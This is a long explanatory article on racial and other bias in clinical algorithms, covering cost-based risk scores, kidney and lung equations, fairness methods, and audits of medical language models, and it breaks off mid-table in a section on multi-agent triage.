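The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, and kept everything else the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The model still did not use race, and its training included no fairness formula.

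Obermeyer told Williams in an interview that the company's technical staff were glad of the chance to fix the problem. Later the company's response took "a turn for the worse", which he attributes to lawyers and risk managers. He would like companies to have somewhere safe to admit such mistakes, because fear of lawsuits has also shaped how others in the industry responded. The 84% figure therefore shows what a new target could do on the company's data, not that hospitals ever used the improved version.

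He advises organisations to list every algorithm they use, find out exactly which variable each one predicts, decide whether it is the right variable, and then check performance overall and by group. He said the vast majority of organisations he worked with did not even have the list. This advice takes little effort to follow, and the second step would have exposed the cost problem without any statistics.

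Obermeyer returned to the subject in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a podcast episode about how far the industry has come since his study. In the viewpoint article *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (November 2026), Runquist writes that US health systems are adopting AI faster than the governance they need to detect inequity, and he wants their leaders to demand transparency from vendors. He also warns that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

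### Asking the patient instead of the radiologist

Changing what a model predicts can also reveal a need that doctors' measurements miss. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out a 2021 study because Pierson and colleagues built an algorithm to remedy a disparity, whereas earlier work had mostly looked for unfair treatment.

Black patients in the United States with osteoarthritis of the knee report much more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, makes the pain worse. Another is that the grade misses damage inside the knee, which is plausible because doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations. Which explanation is right matters for treatment, because surgery can help only if the cause is in the knee.

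Training an algorithm to reproduce the radiologists' grades could not have shown which explanation was right, because the algorithm would have missed whatever the grades missed. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee, using only the X-ray. They developed it on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Stress does not appear on a knee X-ray, so any pain the network could predict probably had a visible physical cause.

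In the test group, Black patients' pain was worse by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43%. The score also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%).

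The network's score still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, and it did better than the grade within racial groups. This suggests that the network was not simply inferring race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients, which was a concern because other image algorithms have inferred race without being trained to do so. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows which features of the knees the network used. Its predictions were also weak for individuals, accounting for about 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

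A simulation estimated that if doctors used the network's score in place of the grade, and classified the same total number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery would double from 11% to 22%. The simulation doesn't show that the additional patients would benefit from surgery, but they were in severe pain, and their X-ray grades had made them less likely to qualify.

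Both this study and Obermeyer's replaced a target that recorded what the health system did or judged with one closer to the patient's condition. Spending depends on access to care as well as need, and a radiologist's grade depends on what the scale's inventors thought worth grading as well as on the knee. A new target helps when it removes a step at which the groups fare differently. Using patients' reports of pain avoids the grading scale, but the reports would be a poor target if members of one group tended to play down their pain.

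Better targets are often scarce. According to slides from the National Academies, every hospital stores X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find. Other targets exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. In another study that Obermeyer described to Williams, he and a colleague predicted whether an emergency patient's test for a heart attack would be positive. Following the model could have avoided about two-thirds of the tests at a Boston hospital. But untested patients had no results, so to find missed heart attacks the researchers had to check what happened to those patients over the next few weeks. Those the model rated high-risk often did badly.

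### Three ways that data fail a group

A model with a good target may still have learned from unsuitable data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems: a group may be missing or too small, its records may be inaccurate or incomplete, or accurate records may reflect an unequal society. WHO suggests oversampling minorities, but this works only for the first problem.

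The most familiar problem is that some groups are missing from the data or underrepresented in it. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm for detecting sudden kidney injury that worked less well for women because of the balance of men and women in its training data. Most health data sets come from a few countries. Adding records from the missing groups usually helps if those people resemble the patients the model will serve. A developer may learn little about a rural clinic's patients from more big-city hospital records.

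Pierson and colleagues tested how much diverse training data matters for an image model by retraining the network without any Black patients and comparing it with networks trained on equally large sets that included them. The network trained without Black patients still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did, while the others averaged 4.9 times as much. Roughly, the grade accounted for 9% of the gap, the new target alone for a fifth, and the new target with diverse data for somewhat over two-fifths, leaving more than half unaccounted for.

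In this experiment, using diverse data added at least as much as changing the target. But the diverse data could help only because the network was trained to predict pain. A network that learned from the same patients to reproduce the radiologists' grades perfectly would have accounted for only 9%.

The second failure is mismeasurement. Pulse oximeters overestimate the oxygen in the blood of people with darker skin. Suppose a hypothetical hospital gives oxygen to anyone who reads below 92%, and its oximeter reads three points too high on dark skin. A dark-skinned patient whose true level is 90% gets a reading of 93% and no oxygen. If developers train a model to predict such readings, data from more dark-skinned patients will make it better at predicting the inflated numbers. The remedy is a better device, or a more accurate blood test to use as the target. With the blood test as the target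 and a record of skin tone, a model could learn to correct the oximeter, and data from more dark-skinned patients would help only then.

The categories used to record people can also misrepresent them. Data sets may merge small ethnic groups into "other", or drop people whose gender does not fit a male-or-female classification. A developer then cannot check whether the model performs poorly for them, even if data were collected from many of them.

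A model's failure is hardest to notice when its data correctly record poorer care. In Obermeyer's study, the bills were accurate and the algorithm was already well calibrated for Black patients' costs. Including five times as many Black patients would have added more records of the same low spending for the same illnesses. The *bias evaluation checklist* gives another example, a stroke model in which sinus infections, accidental injuries and colon cancer screening all predicted strokes. These records have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor lacks such records and may get a low score whatever their real risk.

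### The STANDING Together recommendations

Alderman and colleagues' paper sets out the 29 recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project on data for health AI that ran from 2021 to 2023. Eighteen are for the people who make a data set and 11 are for those who use it.

The makers of a dataset should publish a plain-language description of where the data came from, why they collected them, who paid, and what patients were told about how others would use their records. They should list the groups in the data and any known to be missing, and explain why those groups are missing. Patients should report their own ethnicity and similar characteristics where possible, and the makers should state how many entries are "unknown" or "other". They should say whether some groups have more missing data or less accurate measurements, such as pulse oximeter readings, and identify groups at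 risk of worse health for social reasons.

Developers and other data users have to work out how these limitations could affect their product. The project recommends that they document their choices of data and model design, and test performance across groups, particularly those with worse health. The relevant groups depend on the product's purpose and can combine characteristics, such as older women. This division of work is sensible because a flaw that makes a data set unusable for one purpose may not matter for another.

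Monitoring also conflicts with privacy here. In some countries, a patient identified from a record of sexual orientation could be imprisoned. In such cases the recommendations allow makers to publish only totals for each group. This protects patients, but it prevents users from checking the model's errors by group.

The project consulted widely, though less widely than some descriptions suggest. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later paper, describes four rounds of voting with more than 350 people from 58 countries. According to Alderman and colleagues, 194 people from 25 countries took part in the online votes, and only 71 completed the third round. The larger totals cover everyone who gave input, and the count of 58 countries includes people who only read the drafts on the project's website.

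The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator adopts them, and they do not require a data set to be diverse. A maker who can't meet one should say so and explain why. Such disclosure works best for missing groups and known measurement errors. It works less well for records of unequal care because, as Alderman and colleagues admit, the effects of inequality on data are often diffuse and difficult to detect. A complete and accurate set of insurance claims could meet nearly all of the 18 recommendations for makers. A good description of the data might warn developers that some groups get less care than they need, but the developers would still have to decide not to predict cost.

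## When may a model treat groups differently?

The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness disadvantaged Black patients without using race. For decades, doctors also relied on formulas that did use race, and some of those disadvantaged Black patients too. Fairness depends on what the race term does in a particular formula, so a developer can't make a model fair just by adding or removing race. The best-documented example comes from kidney medicine.

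### Race in the kidney equation

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Measuring kidney function directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly the number of millilitres the kidneys filter per minute. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, studies from the 1990s found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass, which was a misconception and a stereotype. If the explanation were right, creatinine would make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were, so the eGFR equations raised their estimates.

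*No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* sets out in full the standard 2009 equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR), whose last factor is "1.159 if black". For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the equation gives an eGFR of about 18 if he is recorded as white and about 21 if he is recorded as Black. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient therefore started to accumulate waiting time only when their eGFR, calculated without this factor, had fallen to 17.3.

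If the race factor had reflected a biological trait of African people, it should have worked in Africa. *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults* measured kidney function directly in 93 people in Kinshasa and found an average of 92. An older equation gave an average of 105.5 with its race factor and 87.2 without it. The Brazilian study, of 100 people, also found the factor unnecessary, though both studies were small.

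In US data, though, the race factor was not entirely an error. Physician's Weekly quotes the finding that removing it from the old equation without other changes underestimates Black patients' kidney function. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a new equation fitted to everyone's data together. The table gives the median error of each version against direct measurement, in millilitres per minute. HealthDay (2021) also reports the first row.

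| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race factor left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. It raises the estimated number of Black people with chronic kidney disease and leaves the number among others the same or lower. Black patients get earlier diagnosis and access to the transplant list. Some may also get lower doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, and some white and Asian patients with failing kidneys will look healthier than they are.

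A better blood test mostly avoids this trade-off, and better measurement was also the best remedy for the pulse oximeter. Cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that such equations gave results averaging 1.8 too high for both Black and non-Black participants, although the estimate for Black participants was much less certain. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black than in white patients, but found no evidence of this gap for any equation that included cystatin C.

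KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties moving away from race-based tools. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that even in kidney care, health systems have adopted the 2021 equation inconsistently.

### Giving back the waiting time

A new equation did not help people whose waiting time had already started late. OPTN, which runs organ transplantation in the United States, banned race-based estimates from its rules in July 2022. It then gave transplant programmes a year to find the Black patients whose waiting time the old equation had delayed and to backdate it. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 people received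 extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for anyone else.

This is a little surprising, because a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. With a fixed supply, 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 Black candidates would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer per 1,000 others. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) cites an accompanying editorial in which doctors take the result as a refutation of "zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi is more cautious and says that more kidneys may have become available in those years, which seems the likelier explanation. Even if other candidates did lose something, they lost an advantage that a faulty equation had given them, which is a weak basis for a complaint.

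The correction was also much easier for some Black patients to get than others, because programmes needed old laboratory results to recalculate their waiting time. Of the 274 eligible Black candidates at the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 got time back, another 104 lacked the necessary records, and nine had died. Patients whose kidneys failed before any doctor noticed had no old tests, unlike those who had seen a kidney specialist for years. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy might have slightly worsened some inequities of this kind.

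Transplant rates among Black candidates have since fallen by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. Rates fell at the same pace among everyone else, so the decline does not show that the correction is losing its effect. However, a policy that restores lost waiting time can do so only once, and it does not help people who never reach the list.

Researchers could measure this only because transplant records include race. Lapid reports that Khazanchi and colleagues oppose recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the national kidney registry. Their position is consistent, because a hospital can leave race out of an equation and still need it in the records to find out whom the equation harms.

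### Who gained and lost from the lung equations

Doctors test lung function by comparing how much air a patient can blow out with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height could. Until recently, they usually adjusted for race as well. The equations they used predicted lower values for Black people, so the same reading could look normal in a Black patient and impaired in a white one. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that the American Thoracic Society recommended equations without race in April 2023.

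The old expected values came from people who were considered healthy. If bad air or poor housing had already damaged some of these people's lungs, the equations treated the damage as normal for their race. Adjusting for race also did not make the test better at predicting illness. But many patients are close to a threshold, so the choice of equation changes many classifications. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the race-neutral equations made the recorded impairment more severe for 22.8% of Black patients and less severe for 19.3% of white patients.

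Whether that is a gain depends on how the result is used. Across the US population, the change is projected to raise disability payments to Black veterans by about $1.1 billion a year and cut payments to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. Among adults who work with dust or fumes, it would nominally disqualify about 754,000 more Black people from firefighting, and 1.27 million fewer white people. Surgeons who see race-neutral results are also less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients, which spares some of them complications but may deny others a cure.

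It's hard to see how one equation could be fair for all these purposes. A fire service could test whether applicants can do the job, regardless of how their lung volume compares with normal. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* reports that Khazanchi and other doctors have persuaded the American Medical Association to drop race from the next update of the guides that most US states use to judge workers' compensation claims. The doctors also warn against relying too heavily on fixed cut-offs, and they want a remedy, much like the returned waiting time, for workers whose payments the old equations may have reduced.

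### The case for telling a model a patient's race

Despite these examples, there can be good reason for a model to use race. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, give the example of lupus, an autoimmune disease that is more common in women and in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent. A diagnostic model without information on sex or ethnicity would be worse at recognising the disease in the patients most likely to have it.

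Including race in a model can also help when the data are worse for one group, whether or not the groups differ biologically. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, studied the risk of bowel cancer in 77,836 US adults. A family history of cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants, whose family histories are less reliably documented. A model without race treats "no family history" as equally reassuring for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the model's predictions and put more Black people in the high-risk group, which could get them screened.

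Starke and colleagues give schizophrenia as a contrasting example. US doctors are much more likely to diagnose it in Black patients with symptoms of a mood disorder than in white patients with the same symptoms. A model trained on those diagnoses and given patients' race would probably repeat the mistake. The input is the same as in the lupus model, but here the target is unreliable in a way that depends on race. Starke and colleagues admit that for many diseases, nobody knows the cause well enough to tell which case applies. They would judge a model by whether its patients end up better off.

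Race is also a crude proxy for the factors that matter. The kidney equation applied the same 1.159 multiplier to a recent immigrant from Kinshasa and an American with one Black grandparent if both were recorded as Black. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024) warn in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies* that using race as a proxy for genes misses individual variation and can perpetuate stereotypes. A race term may also discourage research. If an equation treats smaller lungs as normal for Black people, researchers have less reason to look for the cause.

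A race term is therefore easiest to defend as a stopgap, when it has been shown to improve care for the group it describes and nobody can yet measure what it stands for. The bowel cancer model might qualify, at least until clinics record family histories properly. The kidney factor did not, because it delayed care and a better test existed. A sex term should meet the same standard, but it is less contested, and the 2021 kidney equation kept one, because average differences in muscle between men and women are large and well understood.

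### Models that work out race for themselves

Removing race from a model's inputs is difficult because, as Starke and colleagues note, the model can infer it from postcodes or income. With images, there may be no race field to remove. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from scans alone. On X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body mass index and the pattern of diseases, which might have explained this result, predicted race much less well, scoring 0.55 and 0.61. The networks still identified race from images so degraded that a person could barely recognise them as X-rays.

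*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that medical imaging models use demographic traits such as race as shortcuts when diagnosing disease. A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily do this. Suppose doctors at one hospital recorded a disease less often in Black patients than they should have. A model trained there could learn to lower its estimate whenever an X-ray resembled a Black patient's, even if it had no record of anyone's race. The hospital would notice only by comparing the model's errors between groups.

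### Methods for closing a gap

Suppose a hospital makes this comparison and finds that a model works worse for one group. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk sort the technical remedies by when developers apply them. Before training, developers can change the data, for example by giving more weight to each record from a small group.

During training, they can add a fairness constraint. An ordinary model learns by minimising its prediction error. A constrained one minimises

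error + λ × gap

where the gap is the difference between groups on the chosen metric and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close it. Worst-group training instead minimises the largest error in any group, so the model improves for whichever group is doing worst at that moment.

After training, developers can set a different threshold for each group. The woman with heart failure who lived two hours from the hospital scored 0.24 and missed the nursing scheme's threshold of 0.30. A threshold of 0.22 for patients who live far away would give her a place. The lower threshold makes sense because the scores understate these patients' need. If the scores were accurate, it would give places to people who needed them less. Group thresholds also require staff to know each patient's group when they use the model, and in some countries they could conflict with anti-discrimination law.

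In an invented example, a model checks for a disease in two groups that each include 1,000 ill people. Its false positive rate is the same in both groups.

| Training | Sensitivity, group 1 | Sensitivity, group 2 | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% | 300 |
| With a fairness constraint | 79% | 79% | 420 |
| Worst-group | 86% | 82% | 320 |

A constraint that removes the gap in prediction quality between two groups can easily harm both. If group 2's records are too poor to support better predictions, the model can close the gap only by discarding information that helps group 1, and some of that information probably helps group 2 too.

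Fairness constraints have had similar effects in practice. In *An empirical characterization of fair machine learning for clinical risk prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2021) trained models to predict several outcomes from several databases of clinical records. When they penalised differences between groups' predictions, nearly every measure of performance got worse within the groups. This is partly because disease rates differ between groups, so a model that makes similar predictions for every group has to ignore real differences in risk.

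*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods. The methods that made performance equal across groups did so by making it worse for every group. Training that aimed to improve performance for the worst-performing group, rather than make it equal, did no better than balancing the data.

A model that is fair where developers built it may not be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues used chest X-rays from six data sets around the world, along with skin and eye images. They could remove demographic shortcuts and close the gaps between groups on data like the training data without losing much accuracy. But the fairest models on that data were often not the fairest at new hospitals, where models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer. A hospital that buys a "debiased" model therefore still has to test it on its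 own patients.

No known method seems to work everywhere, but Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk list settings in which technical methods have reduced racial bias, including predicting deaths in intensive care and detecting diabetic eye disease. They also report that giving some records more weight suited one mental health task and that adding artificial data suited another.

### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that results like these reveal a mistake about the purpose of fairness. Most fairness methods aim to shrink a gap while losing as little accuracy as possible. The formula above doesn't distinguish between raising group 2 and lowering group 1, so developers become strict egalitarians by default, usually without having considered the philosophy. In medicine, the lost accuracy means missed cancers and untreated infections.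 The paper adds that levelling down, by worsening everyone else's care in the name of the disadvantaged group, can stigmatise that group and weaken solidarity with it.

They object that researchers rarely measure or report levelling down, so nobody can justify it, but they don't claim that it is never justified. One possible justification comes from Hardt and colleagues, who point out that rules that lead to levelling down give hospitals a reason to collect better data. That incentive might work on a company that can afford the data, but diagnoses will be missed in patients who fall ill in the meantime, and the better model may never be built.

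The levelling-down objection applies less well to queues. If the nursing scheme has 300 places, it still fills all 300 under a fairer ranking, so any place one group loses goes to another. The dispute is then the ordinary one over whose claim is stronger. Levelling down is a danger mainly in diagnosis and prediction, where an accurate result for one patient takes nothing away from anyone else.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal rates. A developer might require a sensitivity of at least 82% in every group. In the invented example, only worst-group training would pass. The constrained model would fail even though its rates are equal across groups, and the ordinary model would fail because its sensitivity in group 2 is too low. This approach is close to sufficientarianism and has the same weakness, since somebody has to choose the minimum. The ordinary model would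 also pass if the minimum were 80%, and none of the three would pass if it were 90%. If worst-group training is no better than balancing the data, as the X-ray study found, a hospital may need better data or a better target to reach a higher minimum.

### Deciding which gaps to correct

Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues offer a practical procedure in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025). They developed it while working on a model that warns intensive care staff in Bern, Switzerland, up to 12 hours before a patient's circulation fails. Effy Vayena, who co-chaired WHO's expert group, is a co-author.

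Developers start by listing the groups for which the data might be poor, and choose a metric that suits the task. Because a missed circulatory failure can kill, Hoche and colleagues chose sensitivity. Developers then measure the gaps and decide which ones matter. A gap with a clinical cause, such as a disease that is simply harder to predict in some patients, is not unfair, though developers should document it. For the rest, they consider:

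- whether the gap is statistically significant, and also large enough to cause a tangible disadvantage
- how many patients it affects, and how common the condition is among them
- how serious the consequences of an error are

Next they choose whether to aim for the smallest gap between groups or the best result for the worst-off group, and then choose a technique to reach that goal. They should normally prefer the technique that reduces overall performance the least, and the corrected model must not fall below the standard of care. If every technique leaves it below that standard, the hospital should not use the model, or should use it only for patients for whom it works well. Once the model is in use, staff should monitor patients' outcomes and check whether they themselves ignore its alarms more often for some groups.

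In Bern, the model missed 23 more failures among 1,000 men than among 1,000 women who had the same number of failures. Hoche and colleagues thought this difference small enough to accept. Some readers will disagree, because each failure is a life-threatening emergency. The framework deliberately sets no numerical limit on such differences. The model also missed more failures in patients under 65, which the team considered acceptable in principle because errors put younger patients at less risk.

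The model performed far worse for patients with neurological conditions, with a sensitivity of only 0.48. Its definition of circulatory failure included a blood pressure below 65, but these patients were often on drugs that kept their pressure higher, so the definition did not fit them. Here too, standard mitigation (recalibrating the scores and training separate models) did not help, but changing the target did. Raising the blood pressure limit by 10 for these patients increased sensitivity to 0.63 and almost halved the gap, though performance for respiratory patients became slightly worse. This treated groups differently, but hardly anyone would call it unfair.

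The hospital's data did not record ethnicity or income, so the team could not check for gaps between those groups. Even with that data, the framework might not help small groups much. Hoche and colleagues say that if a hospital will see very few patients from a group, correcting the model for them may do more harm than good overall, and the hospital should document the problem and restrict the model's use. That is sensible for one hospital and one model, but if every hospital does the same, most models will be unavailable to members of a small minority.

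### Models that work better for disadvantaged patients

Hoche and colleagues would examine a gap even if it favoured a disadvantaged group. Thomas Grote and Geoff Keeling are more permissive. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, they defend "affirmative algorithms", which perform better for disadvantaged groups. Their example is the network that predicts knee pain from X-rays. Nobody has shown that it is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, but they assume so for the sake of argument.

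They argue that a patient can complain of unfairness only about the final decision. In most clinics a doctor makes that decision with the algorithm's help, so a biased algorithm can offset a biased doctor. Suppose the doctor judges pain correctly for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and the algorithm does the reverse. Grote and Keeling consider several ways to combine them:

- If the doctor always defers to the algorithm, accuracy is 90% for Black patients and 70% for white patients, which is as unfair as before.
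- If they average their scores, Grote and Keeling expect about 80% for both. This is fair, but white patients are worse off than with the doctor alone.
- If the algorithm assesses Black patients and the doctor assesses white patients, both groups get 90%. Grote and Keeling reject this as degrading, because one group would see a doctor's judgement and the other a machine's.
- If the doctor defers only when unsure and the algorithm is confident, both groups might again get 90%.

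Grote and Keeling favour something like the last arrangement, but it depends on doctors knowing when they are likely to be wrong. They cite research showing that some clinicians falsely believe Black people feel less pain. A doctor with that belief would be confidently wrong and would not defer to the algorithm. If the doctor deferred for only half of Black patients, chosen more or less at random, accuracy for Black patients overall would be about 80%, ten points below that for white patients. The doctor would also have little reason to improve. To counter this, Grote and Keeling suggest showing doctors which part of the X-ray influenced the algorithm, and having them assess some Black patients themselves under supervision.

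Under the standard-of-care rule, an algorithm that is right for 70% of white patients falls below the standard for that group if doctors are right for 90%. Hoche and colleagues would restrict it to the patients for whom it works well, in this example Black patients. Grote and Keeling call this arrangement degrading. Their objection seems overstated if the doctor still examines every patient and uses the algorithm as one more test, since people don't object to a blood test merely because it works better for some patients. The objection would be much more convincing if Black patients got the algorithm and no doctor.

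The defence does not apply to models that act without a doctor, such as the cost algorithm when it picked patients automatically. In those cases the model's decision is final, so nothing offsets its bias. Even when a doctor is involved, a hospital has to compare final diagnoses between groups to know whether the two sets of errors cancel out.

Grote and Keeling also require that the algorithm be a suitable way to achieve its purpose. If Black patients' extra knee pain came from stress or heavy work, a more sensitive pain score would send more of them for operations that would not help.

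## Do language models give different patients different care?

The network that predicts knee pain gives every X-ray a score, which researchers can compare between groups. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in prose. If a patient describes chest pain, it might suggest a diagnosis, recommend two tests, omit a third and advise seeing a doctor soon. A hospital has no threshold to adjust in such an answer, and researchers must decide which part of it to count before they can calculate the model's sensitivity or calibration. The answer may also change between attempts, because these models usually choose words partly at random.

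Researchers have measured bias in many ways. The studies in the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* used accuracy scores, probability indices and percentages of groups represented, so their results cannot be combined into one figure. Some researchers ask people to judge a model's whole answers. Others make the model choose from a short list and check whether its choice changes with the patient's description.

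### People judging whole answers

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt, mainly from Google, to judge whole answers. It introduced EquityMedQA, 4,619 questions in seven sets, meant to provoke biased answers. Some questions contain a prejudiced assumption, some concern tropical diseases, and some come in pairs that differ only in the patient's identity or circumstances. Doctors, health equity experts and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2.

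The raters looked for six problems. An answer could be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences, stereotype them, ignore causes of ill health that they can't control, accept the prejudice in a question, or make it harder for them to get care or information. For example, an answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth leaves out men's experiences.

Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, compared with 3.0% of the answers to ordinary health questions. The first figure therefore does not estimate how often patients get biased answers. The rates also depended on who was judging. On one mixed set of questions, doctors reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%, and members of the public reported it more often than either group. Agreement within each group was modest or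 poor, depending on the statistic used to measure it.

Raters missed plain errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and white people differ in skin thickness, and only one of five doctors and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended old kidney function equations that include a race term. A low rate of reported bias may therefore mean only that the raters didn't know what was wrong.

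For the paired questions, Pfohl and colleagues first asked raters whether the ideal answers should differ, as they sometimes should. Good advice on contraception, for example, differs between men and women. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the bias they reported had no clear relation to how similar the model's answers were. The method therefore works best where equal treatment is the right standard, and later studies have mostly kept to such cases.

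### Changing one detail

To run a counterfactual audit of a language model, a researcher writes a case, makes copies that differ only in how they label the patient ("a 47-year-old man", "a 47-year-old Black man"), and has the model choose, for example, between urgent and non-urgent care for each copy. If the answers differ consistently, the label caused the difference. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer or build the causal model that counterfactual fairness requires.

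But the audit can't show which version got the right answer, or how a group fares in practice, where patients differ in their addresses, jobs and medical notes as well as their labels. The algorithm that predicted cost would have passed such an audit, because it never used race.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. It reports a roughly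 six- to sevenfold excess in recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups.

A smaller, earlier version of this study shows how much these differences vary with the decision. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used 500 invented cases, with the patient labelled as a member of one of 23 groups or given no label. They asked each model how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, where to treat them and whether to assess their mental health. The table gives the average difference between the labelled and unlabelled cases, as a percentage of each question's scale.

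| Decision | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Further tests | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Place of treatment | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% | 25.0% |

Differences in urgency ratings were small. Across all nine models, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients got an urgent rating about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often, and when each model was considered separately, the differences were statistically significant in only two. Differences in mental health recommendations were far larger. For a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box, at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was gay, bisexual or transgender, though two doctors who reviewed such cases saw no clinical reason for one.

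The same thing happened when the patient with back pain was heterosexual. This suggests that some models react to any mention of sexuality, perhaps because medical notes rarely mention it unless it is relevant. That would still be a mistake, but a different one from associating being gay with mental illness. An audit that compares each group only with an unlabelled patient can't distinguish these two mistakes.

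The direction of bias also varies between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested higher transfer rates for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women.

### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly have several copies of a language model, called agents, discuss a case before giving an answer. They hope the discussion will average out individual agents' mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether it also averages out bias.

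The study tested five families of models on 120 real emergency cases. The agents rated each patient's urgency on the five-level scale that US emergency departments use, where level 1 is the most urgent. The table shows how often a model's independent answer changed when the patient was Black instead of white. Each row covers 1,440 comparisons from repeated runs of the same 120 cases. The last column is the difference between the two middle columns as a share of all comparisons.

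| Model | Level changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 7.0% |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 6.1% |
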